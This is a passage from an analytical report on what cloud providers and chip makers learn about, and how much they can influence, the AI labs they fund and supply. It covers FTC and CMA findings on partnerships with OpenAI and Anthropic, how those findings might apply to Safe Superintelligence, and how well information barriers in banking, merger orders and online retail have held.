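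The partnerships also included joint work on chips. Anthropic has described a "deep collaboration" with Amazon on future Trainium chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company helped Microsoft refine and test its Maia chip. In at least one partnership, a participant estimated that co-design had given the provider more performance for its money. For this to work, the lab has to tell the chip designers which calculations slow it down and what it wants to run next, so they learn something about models the lab has not yet built.

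Another reason at least one provider took part was to make sure that a major lab did not train its models only on a competitor's chips.

Model marketplaces give a provider information about many more developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run one, where they offer their own models alongside other developers'. The provider can see which models customers use and how much. At least one provider compared usage of its own models with usage of other developers' models, and considered the results when making business decisions.

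This can happen even to a developer that has no partnership with the provider. Microsoft said in 2024 that its catalogue held nearly 1,700 models, and the FTC studied only one of Microsoft's partnerships. FTC staff did not say what the providers do with what they see. A provider might build its own version of a type of model that sells well, or decide that the market for it is already taken.

### What the providers hoped to gain

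The study includes evidence of providers' motives. At least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" "until our own model is competitive". A provider warned in an internal document that it might miss the chance to develop the intellectual property it needed if it waited for its own models to mature. By working with the lab, it could "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". A provider in this position is learning from the lab while planning to compete with it.

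At one provider, however, executives agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when the company had already invested in a lab. At least at that point, they saw the partnership as a substitute for building models in-house. FTC staff did not say whether this was the same provider that had seen its partnership as a bridge, at a different time, or another one. By the time staff published the study, all three providers were developing their own models.

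The companies were aware of the tension. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. A respondent described the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Staff did not identify the respondent, so the remark could show that a lab feared its own backer, or it could be a provider's comment on what its competitors were doing.

A provider that wants to learn from a lab does not breach the lab's trust if the lab has agreed to teach it. Both sides signed these contracts, and the labs received computing power at discounts that were sometimes much larger than those advertised. A provider would misuse information if it went beyond what the lab had agreed to, such as by giving its model developers data that the lab had supplied only for billing or technical support. The published parts of the study include no such case, but they do establish that at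 least one provider entered a partnership partly to catch up with the lab.

### Separate teams and linked deals

A provider can try to manage its conflicts of interest by giving each role to different people. At least one of the three providers had said publicly that its cloud deal with a lab was separate from its investment, and that one team decided to invest and another negotiated the cloud commitment.

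FTC staff found documents suggesting that multiple respondents saw the investments and the cloud commitments as linked. One provider listed the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. One provider also saw little risk in building data centres for a lab, because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

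These documents do not prove that the public claim was false. Two teams can negotiate separately while the executives above them treat the results as a single deal, and staff wrote only that respondents "may" have viewed the two as linked. But if the executives did treat them as a single deal, separating the teams made little difference, because the people who approved the investment would still have known how much cloud revenue it was likely to bring.

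For a lab that worries about its secrets, the separation between the cloud staff who serve it and the researchers who build the provider's own models matters more. The study contains little about this. After a year with the companies' documents, the FTC's technology staff either did not know how providers share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams or could not say. In a blog post on the day of publication, they listed this among the questions for future work.

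### Documented access and possible consequences

Section 4 of the study describes the terms of the partnerships and is the source of almost everything above about access. Section 5, "Areas to Watch", discusses possible consequences, mostly using "may", "might" and "could". In it, staff suggested that providers could use what they learned to improve their own models, including ones that compete with the labs', or to adjust their products to match what customers were buying.

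FTC staff wrote on the report's cover that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. They explained that analyzing the effects on competition would require evidence from other companies and was beyond the scope of their work. They also cautioned that terms they found in three partnerships might not apply to others.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish, according to the FTC's press release, but two of them objected to Section 5. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the deals. He wrote that the FTC should not have published speculation and that readers should skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

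Melissa Holyoak joined that statement and added her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), in which she wrote that the study gave "a more granular understanding than previously available" of the partnerships. She had opposed publishing an earlier FTC study of companies that manage prescription drug benefits, so she did not approve such work automatically.

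The dissent is persuasive about the predictions. Staff did not show that any provider had gained an advantage from a lab's information, or that any lab had been harmed as a result. To measure an advantage, they also needed to know what cloud companies without a partnership already knew, and they acknowledged that they had not found this out. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) illustrates the danger Ferguson had in mind. It presents a line about "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms" as an FTC warning about such partnerships, but staff were quoting a 2023 newspaper article by Khan about the spread of AI in general.

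Section 5 is still worth reading because some of the evidence appears only there. It includes the remarks about "cloning" and about learning the "art" of refining models, and it describes a provider that compared its own models' sales with those of others. Readers can keep the quotations from company documents and set aside the forecasts around them.

The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the study as a "nothing-burger" with no disturbing findings. That is fair in the sense that staff uncovered no wrongdoing, but they had not set out to look for any. Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, defended the results of the company's partnership, saying it had enabled "one of the most successful AI startups in the world", but that has no bearing on what Microsoft learned through the partnership.

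Lawyers disagreed about how much the study would matter to a new administration. Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025), in *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, looked to the study and the two dissenters' statements for signs of what the incoming majority would do. Ferguson, after all, had also written that the FTC must stop large technology companies from controlling AI innovators to protect themselves. By August, Weber and Levesque (2025) thought the study's significance was uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

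The evidence is also getting old. Groza (2025), in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, dates the gradual loosening of Microsoft's ties with OpenAI to June 2024, before the companies had finished supplying documents to the FTC. Google and Anthropic, meanwhile, have moved closer together. FTC staff wrote in January 2025 that customers could use Google's chips (TPUs) only through Google's cloud, but Anthropic is now due to get TPUs through Broadcom as well, under an expansion announced in April 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026).

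Some channels could carry information that a safety regulator would want, although this is an inference from a study of competition. An engineer working inside a lab, or a provider with access to its testing procedures, might notice that a model had a dangerous ability or that the lab had cut a test short. Weekly revenue figures would reveal neither. FTC staff mentioned safety only briefly, noting that after Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information through regular meetings, meant partly to strengthen collaboration on "safety and security".

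### The same channels at Safe Superintelligence

The FTC did not study SSI, so applying its findings to that lab is guesswork, though the public facts narrow the possibilities. Several of the channels that FTC staff described depend on sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had paying customers, but SSI has none and, according to Dina, has no plans to sell anything soon, so those channels can't exist there yet.

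| Channel | Evidence from the three partnerships | Could it exist at SSI? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and development methods | Multiple partnerships gave access | Yes; Nvidia saw some research before investing |
| Embedded engineers | At least one partnership allowed exchanges | Yes, but no one has reported any |
| Revenue and customer data | At least one provider received it | No, but investors may see spending and cash |
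| Future computing needs | One provider called its view a "crystal ball" | Yes, for any large supplier |
| Model outputs as training data | At least one provider planned to use them | Only by special agreement |
| Chip co-design | Multiple providers took part | Yes with Nvidia; unknown with Google |
| Marketplace usage | At least one provider used it in decisions | No |

SSI offers no models on anyone's marketplace, so Google can't watch which ones customers prefer. SSI also has no product whose outputs Google or anyone else could collect. Its researchers presumably run experimental models, and some of the outputs have probably passed through Google's data centres. But whatever the FTC found about other partnerships, nothing public suggests that Google has a right to look at SSI's outputs, and doing so without permission would be misuse of a customer's data.

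Information about computing needs could reveal more about SSI than about Anthropic. Anthropic may order more chips for a larger training run or to serve more customers, while SSI would most likely order more because its research requires it. When SSI announced its expansion on Nvidia's machines, it wrote that its research had reached the point of being "worth scaling". A supplier that discussed the order beforehand would have known this before the public did, and in more detail.

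An embedded engineer might also learn more at SSI than at a larger lab, because SSI is, as co-founder Daniel Levy describes it, a small team with a big computer. A visiting engineer at a company of thousands may work on one component and hear little about the rest, but it would be harder to help a small team with a single goal without learning what everyone else was doing. SSI could respond by not admitting visitors.

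Nvidia's position is clearer than Google's. Nvidia saw some of SSI's research before their deal. This is similar to the access to methods that FTC staff found in multiple partnerships, although those partners got access under their agreements. The joint hardware work that Nvidia announced is a form of chip co-design. Neither Nvidia nor SSI has disclosed what Nvidia saw or who at Nvidia was allowed to see it.

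Google may have learned much less about SSI than the providers in the FTC's study learned about their partner labs. Those providers were by far the labs' largest source of both money and computing power, which gave them leverage to ask for access. SSI raised much of its early money from investment firms such as Greenoaks and Andreessen Horowitz, so it had less need to trade its research for funding. It also had a reason to refuse Google, because Google is a direct competitor.

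Google may therefore have dealt with SSI mostly as a compute provider, and know how many TPUs the lab rents and what its engineers have asked for help with. If Alphabet did invest, its shares may also have given it a right to financial statements or briefings on the research. The investment agreement would show whether they did, but Alphabet has not confirmed that one exists.

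## Whether a stake gives influence over the lab

Amazon and Google each own about a seventh of Anthropic but have no ordinary voting rights. If they could still influence the lab's decisions, they could press for more safety testing or an earlier release. They would also share responsibility for the result, so their accounts of the lab's conduct would be less independent.

Influence is the ability to change what a lab decides. It differs from ownership, which is a claim on the lab's value, and from control, which is the power to make the lab's decisions. It also differs from information, since a provider may know a lab's plans in detail without having any say in them.

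UK merger law recognises three levels of control, which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has applied to three AI partnerships. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains these levels. A company with "material influence" can affect another's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing a proposal. A company with "de facto control" can determine that policy, and one with a "controlling interest" has full legal control. The CMA sees no clear boundary between material influence and de facto control, so it looks at how the companies deal with each other in practice as well as at their contracts.

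### Board seats and consultation

The most direct way to influence a company is to vote for its directors or sit on its board. Agreements signed in 2019 and 2021 gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's governing nonprofit. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreements did not include it.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, according to FTC staff. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing potential conflicts of interest involving AI start-ups backed by his venture capital firm, Greylock. He stayed on Microsoft's board.

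Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it helped to reverse the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November and also removed him as a director. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who did. By the evening of 21 November, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman and replace much of the board.

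The CMA read Microsoft's and OpenAI's internal documents and concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. It called Microsoft an influential actor rather than the driver of events, because OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors through Altman, but its role was not decisive.

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's nonprofit board who could follow discussions but not vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, which Reuters described as a move to stave off antitrust scrutiny. It still met with OpenAI regularly, so giving up the seat probably reduced its formal standing more than its access.

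As far as is known, Amazon and Google have never had a comparable seat at Anthropic, but they obtained rights to be consulted. Amazon may advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and raise concerns with them, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google has a similar right to consult and advise, under a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of that letter only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon, according to its *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The partners' public announcements had not mentioned the letter.

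A lab that must consult a provider can still reject its advice, but managers may listen more carefully to an adviser that also allocates their chips. FTC staff found that at least one partnership also gave the provider advance notice of important decisions, which would allow it to object before the lab publicly committed to them. The staff added that providers had used their rights to varying degrees.

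### Chips, customers and further funding

A provider can put pressure on a lab that depends on it. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive compute provider for years, and the CMA found that this gave it "a means to exert significant pressure" on the lab. The published decision omits most of the examples, but it discloses that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

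OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence it. In September 2024, it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring in which Microsoft's consent mattered, so it may have wanted the regulator on its side. But the CMA also relied on internal documents, including Microsoft's.

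A lab can reduce this pressure by using several suppliers, though switching takes time. FTC staff noted that software written for one kind of AI chip may not work on another, and that a lab may have promised to spend a large sum with its current provider.

Contracts can also restrict how a lab sells its models. In at least one partnership that FTC staff studied, the lab effectively could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on the provider's cloud. It also could not offer its direct customers substantially better models. Such a clause might hinder a lab that wanted to try out a risky model on a small group of its own customers first.

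Anthropic depends on its providers for customers as well as chips. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill these customers and pass the money on after deducting fees. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A provider could hurt Anthropic without reducing its chip supply by giving Claude less prominence in its marketplace, although it would lose fees and annoy customers who wanted Claude.

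The prospect of more money also gives an investor influence. Nolan reports that most of what Google offered Anthropic in April 2026 depends on milestones, which are not public. If any of them required Anthropic to reach a sales target or release a model by a certain date, a delay for safety testing could be expensive.

Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic, by contrast, places the conditions on Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors writes that the facility becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing power, and expires 30 months after Anthropic's flotation, which would be in May 2029. Anthropic could also pay for a long delay from its own large cash reserves.

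SSI is in a weaker position. It needs chips and will need more money from investors until it has something to sell, although it has no sales that a marketplace could threaten. Nvidia became a second large supplier in July 2026, which probably reduced any leverage Google had. But if SSI expands as planned, Nvidia will provide most of its computing power within a year. Neither Nvidia nor Google has disclosed whether it has a board seat or consultation rights at SSI.

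### The argument from non-voting stock

Some defenders of these partnerships argue that a provider with a minority stake has little power over a lab. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, told the CMA that Amazon would not be able to materially influence Anthropic's strategy because it was taking a minority stake, Anthropic remained a separate company and the deal was not exclusive (CCIA, 2024).

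Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes. This seems to strengthen the case that they have no conflict of interest. The argument is that shareholders exercise power by voting, so partners without votes have no influence, and a conflict requires influence.

The partners have no votes and cannot gain any by converting their shares, but ordinary shares would not have given them much power either. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. EconoTimes reports that Amazon is projected to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the IPO. If all Class N shares had one vote each, Amazon would have only about 7% of the total. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely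 and notes that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. The founders' control protects Anthropic from a takeover by its partners more than Class N's lack of votes does.

A provider can have power over a lab without holding votes. Its consultation rights come from contracts, and its power over chips or marketplace sales comes from its business as a supplier, whatever class of shares it holds. Microsoft had no director at OpenAI and few formal rights over its policy, yet it acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence the lab since 2019.

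A limit on shares does not necessarily limit funding. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Class N stock alongside Anthropic's flotation. EconoTimes reports that if the purchase would take Google over its ownership limit, it receives fewer shares and provides the rest of the money through a note, a form of debt. The note would make Google a larger creditor of Anthropic instead of a larger shareholder.

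A provider with no influence over the lab could still have a conflict of interest. A Google executive deciding whether to disclose a damaging fact about Anthropic would have as much of Google's money at stake as if its Anthropic shares had votes.

### The British decisions

Between 2023 and 2025, the CMA examined Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's partnerships and decided each time, for different reasons, that it had no power to review the deal as a merger.

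In September 2024, the CMA found that it could not review Amazon's deal with Anthropic, so it never decided whether Amazon had material influence over the lab. It could review the deal only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and neither was true. The CMA added that an agreement to supply compute could create material influence if it made a lab dependent on the provider, and that rights to consult and advise could contribute to it.

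Anthropic has since grown far beyond that size. Even 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be $332 million. Low turnover would therefore be unlikely to exempt a new deal from review.

In November 2024 the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no voting rights or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. Anthropic also had other sources of compute, customers and funding. The CMA cautioned that a supplier could have material influence even without an exclusive contract.

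This is the best evidence that a provider can own a large non-voting stake without directing the lab's business, because officials checked what the companies did as well as what their contracts allowed. But it covers a period when Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic has since arranged to buy far more of Google's chips, though it has also added Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers and has much more money of its own.

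The Microsoft case took longest, from December 2023 to March 2025. The CMA opened it after Altman's return to OpenAI to find out whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control, and decided that it had not. Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence", but OpenAI had found new investors, made deals with other companies and obtained compute elsewhere. The CMA could not review the material influence itself because Microsoft had acquired it in 2019, too long ago.

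The law firm Macfarlanes said the initial announcement did not make entirely clear why an inquiry mainly about jurisdiction had taken 15 months. During that time, the companies changed important terms of the partnership. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it had loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI, and officials gave particular weight to this change. The case for de facto control would have been stronger if they had decided a year earlier.

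Foxglove, a campaign group, said the outcome showed that the CMA had been "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. The group pointed to the British government's call for regulators to help economic growth. The published reasoning gives some support to a less political explanation, that merger law depends on whether control has changed hands and is poorly suited to influence that existed from the start. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

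Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed all three decisions, warned against reading the Microsoft decision as a clean bill of health, ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports. The CMA wrote that it had not concluded that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

We can conclude even less about safety from these decisions, because officials were examining who shaped the labs' commercial policy. OpenAI told them that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products, but the decision did not depend on whether that was true of safety. The CMA also did not have to ask whether a provider would keep a lab's secrets or report its failings. Even if Google had no say in Anthropic's decisions, it could still have reasons to copy Anthropic's methods or stay silent about Anthropic's mistakes.

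### The Google search case and later US enforcement

The US government came closest to breaking up one of these relationships in its antitrust case over Google's search business. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. That November, the Justice Department proposed forcing Google to sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, which would have included Anthropic. The department was concerned that Google could use such investments to protect its search business from new AI rivals.

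Anthropic objected to a forced sale. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead that Google notify the government before making future AI investments. Mehta's remedies ruling in September 2025 restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He did not order Google to sell Chrome or any AI stake. Because the government had dropped its demand about AI stakes, he did not have to decide whether Google influenced Anthropic.

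The FTC opened a broad antitrust inquiry into Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses, according to press reports from late 2024. In April 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft to ask about their partnerships with AI labs. A letter from individual senators can embarrass a company but cannot compel an answer or change a contract.

Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that in September 2026 the FTC also began investigating whether OpenAI and Anthropic might be harming consumers. On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its first public prospectus, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Unlike the FTC's 2025 study, which examined how the labs' partners could affect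 them and competition, this consumer protection inquiry concerns how the labs affect the public.

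## How information barriers work, and how well they have held

Google could keep its cloud business, its AI lab and any stake in SSI, and still try to stop what one part of the company learns from reaching another. The usual method is an information barrier, or firewall, which combines rules, access controls and limits on who works where. Banks have used them for decades, because the same bank may lend to a company and trade its shares. US authorities have also imposed them on suppliers that merged with a competitor of their own customers, a position similar to that of a compute provider that owns an AI lab. The best evidence on whether barriers work comes from online retail and banking, where several barriers seem to have leaked.

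### The parts of a barrier

A barrier protects only the information its rules define, and anything else can be shared freely within the company. If Google wrote a definition for SSI, it might include SSI's code, training data, support requests and chip orders. A narrower rule about "customer data" might cover the files SSI stores but leave out Google's own record of how many chips SSI used.

The company then has to decide who may see the information and what they may do with it. Limits on how the information is used matter because the same fact can have proper and improper uses. A Google engineer may need to know how large SSI's next order will be so they can install enough power for it. A DeepMind researcher would learn from the same figure how fast SSI was scaling up.

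Access controls enforce these rules in software. Only people on an approved list can open a file, and logs record who opened it and when. A log could show that a DeepMind researcher had looked at SSI's support requests, but it would not capture what employees tell each other in conversation.

Employees who change teams also still remember what they have seen. A company can cancel their access in minutes, but it can only ask them not to use what they remember. Some barriers therefore include a cooling-off period, during which a person who has seen a customer's secrets may not work on a competing product.

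A compliance officer usually approves exceptions, reviews the logs and investigates suspected leaks. Because the company employs this officer, regulators sometimes add an outside monitor. Penalties range from dismissal to damages and fines, but they deter people only if a leak is likely to be discovered.

### The legal duty on brokers

In the United States, securities firms must have such barriers. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to write, maintain and enforce policies "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse of material non-public information. Roughly, this means facts that would matter to investors but are not yet public. Congress added the requirement in 1988, after a series of insider trading scandals.

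A typical firm keeps a confidential watch list of companies it has inside information about, and its compliance staff review trades in those companies' shares. If the risk grows, they can move a company to a restricted list and limit or ban trading. A banker who needs a trader's opinion on a secret deal has to bring the trader "over the wall". After that, the trader may not trade in that company until the news is public.

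The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, can punish a firm for a weak barrier without proving that anyone traded on a secret. This makes enforcement much easier, because investigators can examine a firm's procedures but can rarely establish what a trader was thinking. In 2012 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $22 million to settle charges from the SEC and an industry regulator over weekly "huddles" in which its research analysts shared trading ideas with its traders.

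SEC examiners reviewed brokers' barriers that same year and found that staff with inside information often dealt with sales and trading staff informally, without keeping records. They were also concerned that firms did little to monitor senior executives "above the wall", the bankers' term for those who routinely receive inside information.

No comparable US law requires a compute provider to separate its cloud staff from its model developers. A lab can rely on its contract and on general trade secret law, but both help mainly after the lab has discovered a leak.

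### Three orders for suppliers that compete with their customers

Google has already operated under an order of this kind. In 2011 it bought ITA Software, whose QPX program works out airfares for travel websites. Google planned its own flight search service, so it would be both supplying those websites and competing with them. It accepted conditions without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2011) required Google to keep licensing QPX to the websites on fair terms and to build a firewall around what it learned from them.

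Employees who worked day to day on Google's flight search could not see a website's QPX settings or its confidential product and marketing plans unless the website agreed in writing. Exceptions covered some former ITA staff whom the Justice Department approved, and information bundled into fault reports. Google could use the websites' confidential information to serve and bill them and to forecast how much capacity it would need. It could also study queries and errors to improve its airfare engines, including any it kept for itself, as long as it did not extract an identifiable website's settings.

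The rule for employees who changed jobs was lenient. Google could move anyone to any position, and the judgment generally did not treat people as having used confidential information if they relied only on "unaided memory". This exception did not cover anyone who had memorised the information on purpose or who meant to evade the judgment. A similar exception in AI could make a barrier much less effective, because an important training method may fit in a few sentences that an employee could easily remember.

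Google had 30 days to submit a detailed compliance plan, which the Justice Department could reject. The department could also inspect records, interview employees and ask for a list of employees who had seen confidential information and also had other duties. Google had to run a web page for complaints and forward them to the department twice a year. The court did not appoint an independent monitor.

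Broadcom accepted a stricter separation in 2017 so that it could buy Brocade for $5.9 billion. Brocade and Cisco were the only two makers of fibre channel switches, which connect servers to storage in data centres. Broadcom supplied the custom chip inside Cisco's switches, so the purchase would make it the owner of Cisco's only competitor in that market. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* explains that switch makers and chip suppliers design these chips together. Anthropic and Amazon work together on Trainium in much the same way. The FTC feared that Broadcom could use Cisco's secrets to weaken Cisco as a competitor, or that the two switch makers could coordinate more easily.

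Under the order, the Broadcom group that served Cisco had to use separate facilities and a separate computer system. Only authorised people could see Cisco's information, and each had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They could use it only to design, make and sell chips for Cisco. Anyone who left the group had to wait twelve months before working on competing switches or on Brocade's chips for them. The FTC would also appoint a monitor for five years and could extend the term to ten.

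Northrop Grumman's purchase of Orbital ATK in 2018, for about $7.8 billion, also raised a concern about supply. Northrop was one of four companies able to build missile systems for the US government, and Orbital ATK was one of two viable suppliers of the solid rocket motors that propel them. According to the FTC's *Northrop Grumman Corporation and Orbital ATK, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2018), Northrop could have withheld motors from competing missile makers or sold them on worse terms. It could also have seen the designs those companies must share with their motor supplier.

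The order banned discrimination in price, schedule, quality, staffing and several other respects whenever Northrop was competing for a missile contract. Northrop had to set up a separate team for each rival that wanted its motors, and keep these teams apart from its own missile team. If Google followed this model, one group of engineers would serve SSI, another would serve Anthropic, and neither would work with DeepMind. This would protect the labs from each other as well as from Google.

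A Defense Department compliance officer oversaw the arrangement and could interview staff, inspect facilities, demand documents and hire advisers at Northrop's expense. The department also buys the missiles, so it had its own reasons to want a fair competition. But the Department of Defense's *Notice to Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* (2024) gives the role to an official who also directs the department's work on global investment and economic security.

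### The executives above the wall

Northrop's order also dealt with executives who had to supervise both businesses. It allowed a "Management Oversight Group" to receive some of a competitor's confidential information, but not to use it to help Northrop's own bid. Northrop's chief legal officer had to check each disclosure beforehand, and the compliance officer could review the information. The group could never see a competitor's overall price or bidding strategy, or anything unrelated to the supply of motors.

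Boeing, a competing missile maker, thought these protections were too weak. It asked the FTC to bar members of the group from influencing the terms of Northrop's own bids, and to have the compliance officer see confidential information before they did. It also wanted the officer to review every Northrop missile proposal before submission. The FTC (2018) refused all three requests, writing that the existing safeguards should prevent misuse without "burdensome and unnecessary scrutiny". It also worried that prior review could delay military purchases or make them more expensive.

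In the Google judgment, the strictest ban applied to employees making day-to-day decisions about flight search, so it probably didn't cover the chief executive. The limits on how Google could use the information still applied to everyone. Both orders therefore relied partly on senior people to disregard what they knew from one matter when deciding another.

### How the Northrop barrier held

In October 2019, sixteen months after issuing the order, the FTC began investigating whether Northrop was complying with it. ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022) reports that Northrop's chief executive denied any breach. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed opposes Northrop bid to remove firewall on solid rocket motor business* (2026) cites press reports from 2022 that the agency was considering legal action. No public finding against Northrop seems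 to have followed.

The dispute was partly about a competition already under way when the companies merged, to build the next US intercontinental ballistic missile. Boeing withdrew in July 2019, objecting that Northrop's control of the motors gave it an unfair advantage, and Northrop won the contract the following year as the only bidder. The episode suggests that a firewall may do little to reassure a customer that doubts it will get fair prices and timely supplies, though it does not show that Boeing's secrets leaked.

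The penalty was also small for a company of Northrop's size, given that a single missile contract can be worth billions. The FTC (2018) put the maximum at $41,484 per violation, although US law can count each day of a continuing violation separately.

In April 2026, Northrop asked the FTC to cancel the order, which had twelve years left to run. The company argued that new motor makers had entered the market and that the order's administrative burden slowed production. Lockheed Martin, one of its customers, replied that none of the newcomers had reached full production and that Northrop was still the only supplier of some large motors. In November, the agency compromised by keeping the order only for missile competitions that involve large motors (Newsroom America, *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors*, 2026). Labs change suppliers and products much faster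 than missile makers do, so a company under a similar order for AI would probably ask to loosen it sooner.

No breach of the Google or Broadcom firewalls has become public, but that is weak evidence that they worked, because leaks that nobody noticed would not have become public either.

### Technical limits

All of these orders depended at least partly on people following rules. Technical measures can make some information unreadable to the provider, so the customer doesn't have to trust the provider's staff as much.

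Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored files but often keep the keys too. A customer can instead keep its keys in a system outside the provider's control and refuse to release them. This protects stored files, but chips have to work on the data to train a model, and in ordinary cloud computing the data is unencrypted in the machine's memory while they do.

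Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. A processor with this feature keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area that the provider's software cannot read. Before sending anything secret, the customer checks what software the processor is running, a process called attestation. The processor produces a statement identifying that software, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the signature and the software are what the customer expects, the customer sends the keys needed to unlock its data. Nvidia has offered this feature on its data-centre GPUs since the H100 generation.

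The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If SSI rents Nvidia GPUs from Google, Nvidia vouches for the chip. If SSI rents TPUs, Google both designed the chip and runs the data center, so any attestation would ultimately depend on trusting the company SSI wants protection from.

Someone with physical access to the machines may also be able to break the protection. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device built for under $1,000 reads traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and used them to undermine Nvidia's attestation. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent such physical attacks. A compute provider has physical access to every machine it rents out, although an attack on a customer would be a deliberate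 break-in and hard to explain as a mistake.

The table compares what each measure hides if it works as intended.

| Measure | What it hides from the provider | What the provider can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in a contract | Nothing; staff agree not to look or misuse | Anything its systems can reach |
| Customer-held encryption keys | Stored files | Data in use, plus the number of chips and when they run |
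| Confidential computing | Code and data in use | Number of chips, running times, power use and network traffic |
| Chips in another company's data centre | Nearly all activity on the machines | Size and date of the chip order |

Encryption cannot hide how many chips a customer is renting, because the provider has to power, cool and bill for them. The provider can learn more from that number about SSI than about a lab that also uses chips to serve customers.

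### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon sells its own products in its online shop, so the other companies that sell there are both its customers and its competitors. It had a voluntary information barrier, and in July 2019 one of its lawyers told Congress that Amazon did not use individual sellers' data directly to compete with them.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2020 that employees in Amazon's private-label business, which develops its own-brand goods, had used data on independent sellers to develop competing products. The newspaper had interviewed more than 20 former employees of the business and seen internal documents. Amazon's rules barred private-label employees from looking at a single seller's figures, but some asked analysts with wider access to prepare reports for them. Others used "aggregate" data on products for which one seller made almost all the sales. In one case,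 an employee examined detailed figures on a small company's car-boot organiser before Amazon launched similar products.

Amazon said that such conduct would violate its policies and opened an internal investigation. When Congress questioned Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, that July, he said, "I can't guarantee you that that policy has never been violated." Politico later reported that an internal audit in 2015 had found that about 4,700 employees working on Amazon's own sales had unauthorised access to sellers' data. The auditors identified one who had used it to improve sales, though misuse is much harder to count than access.

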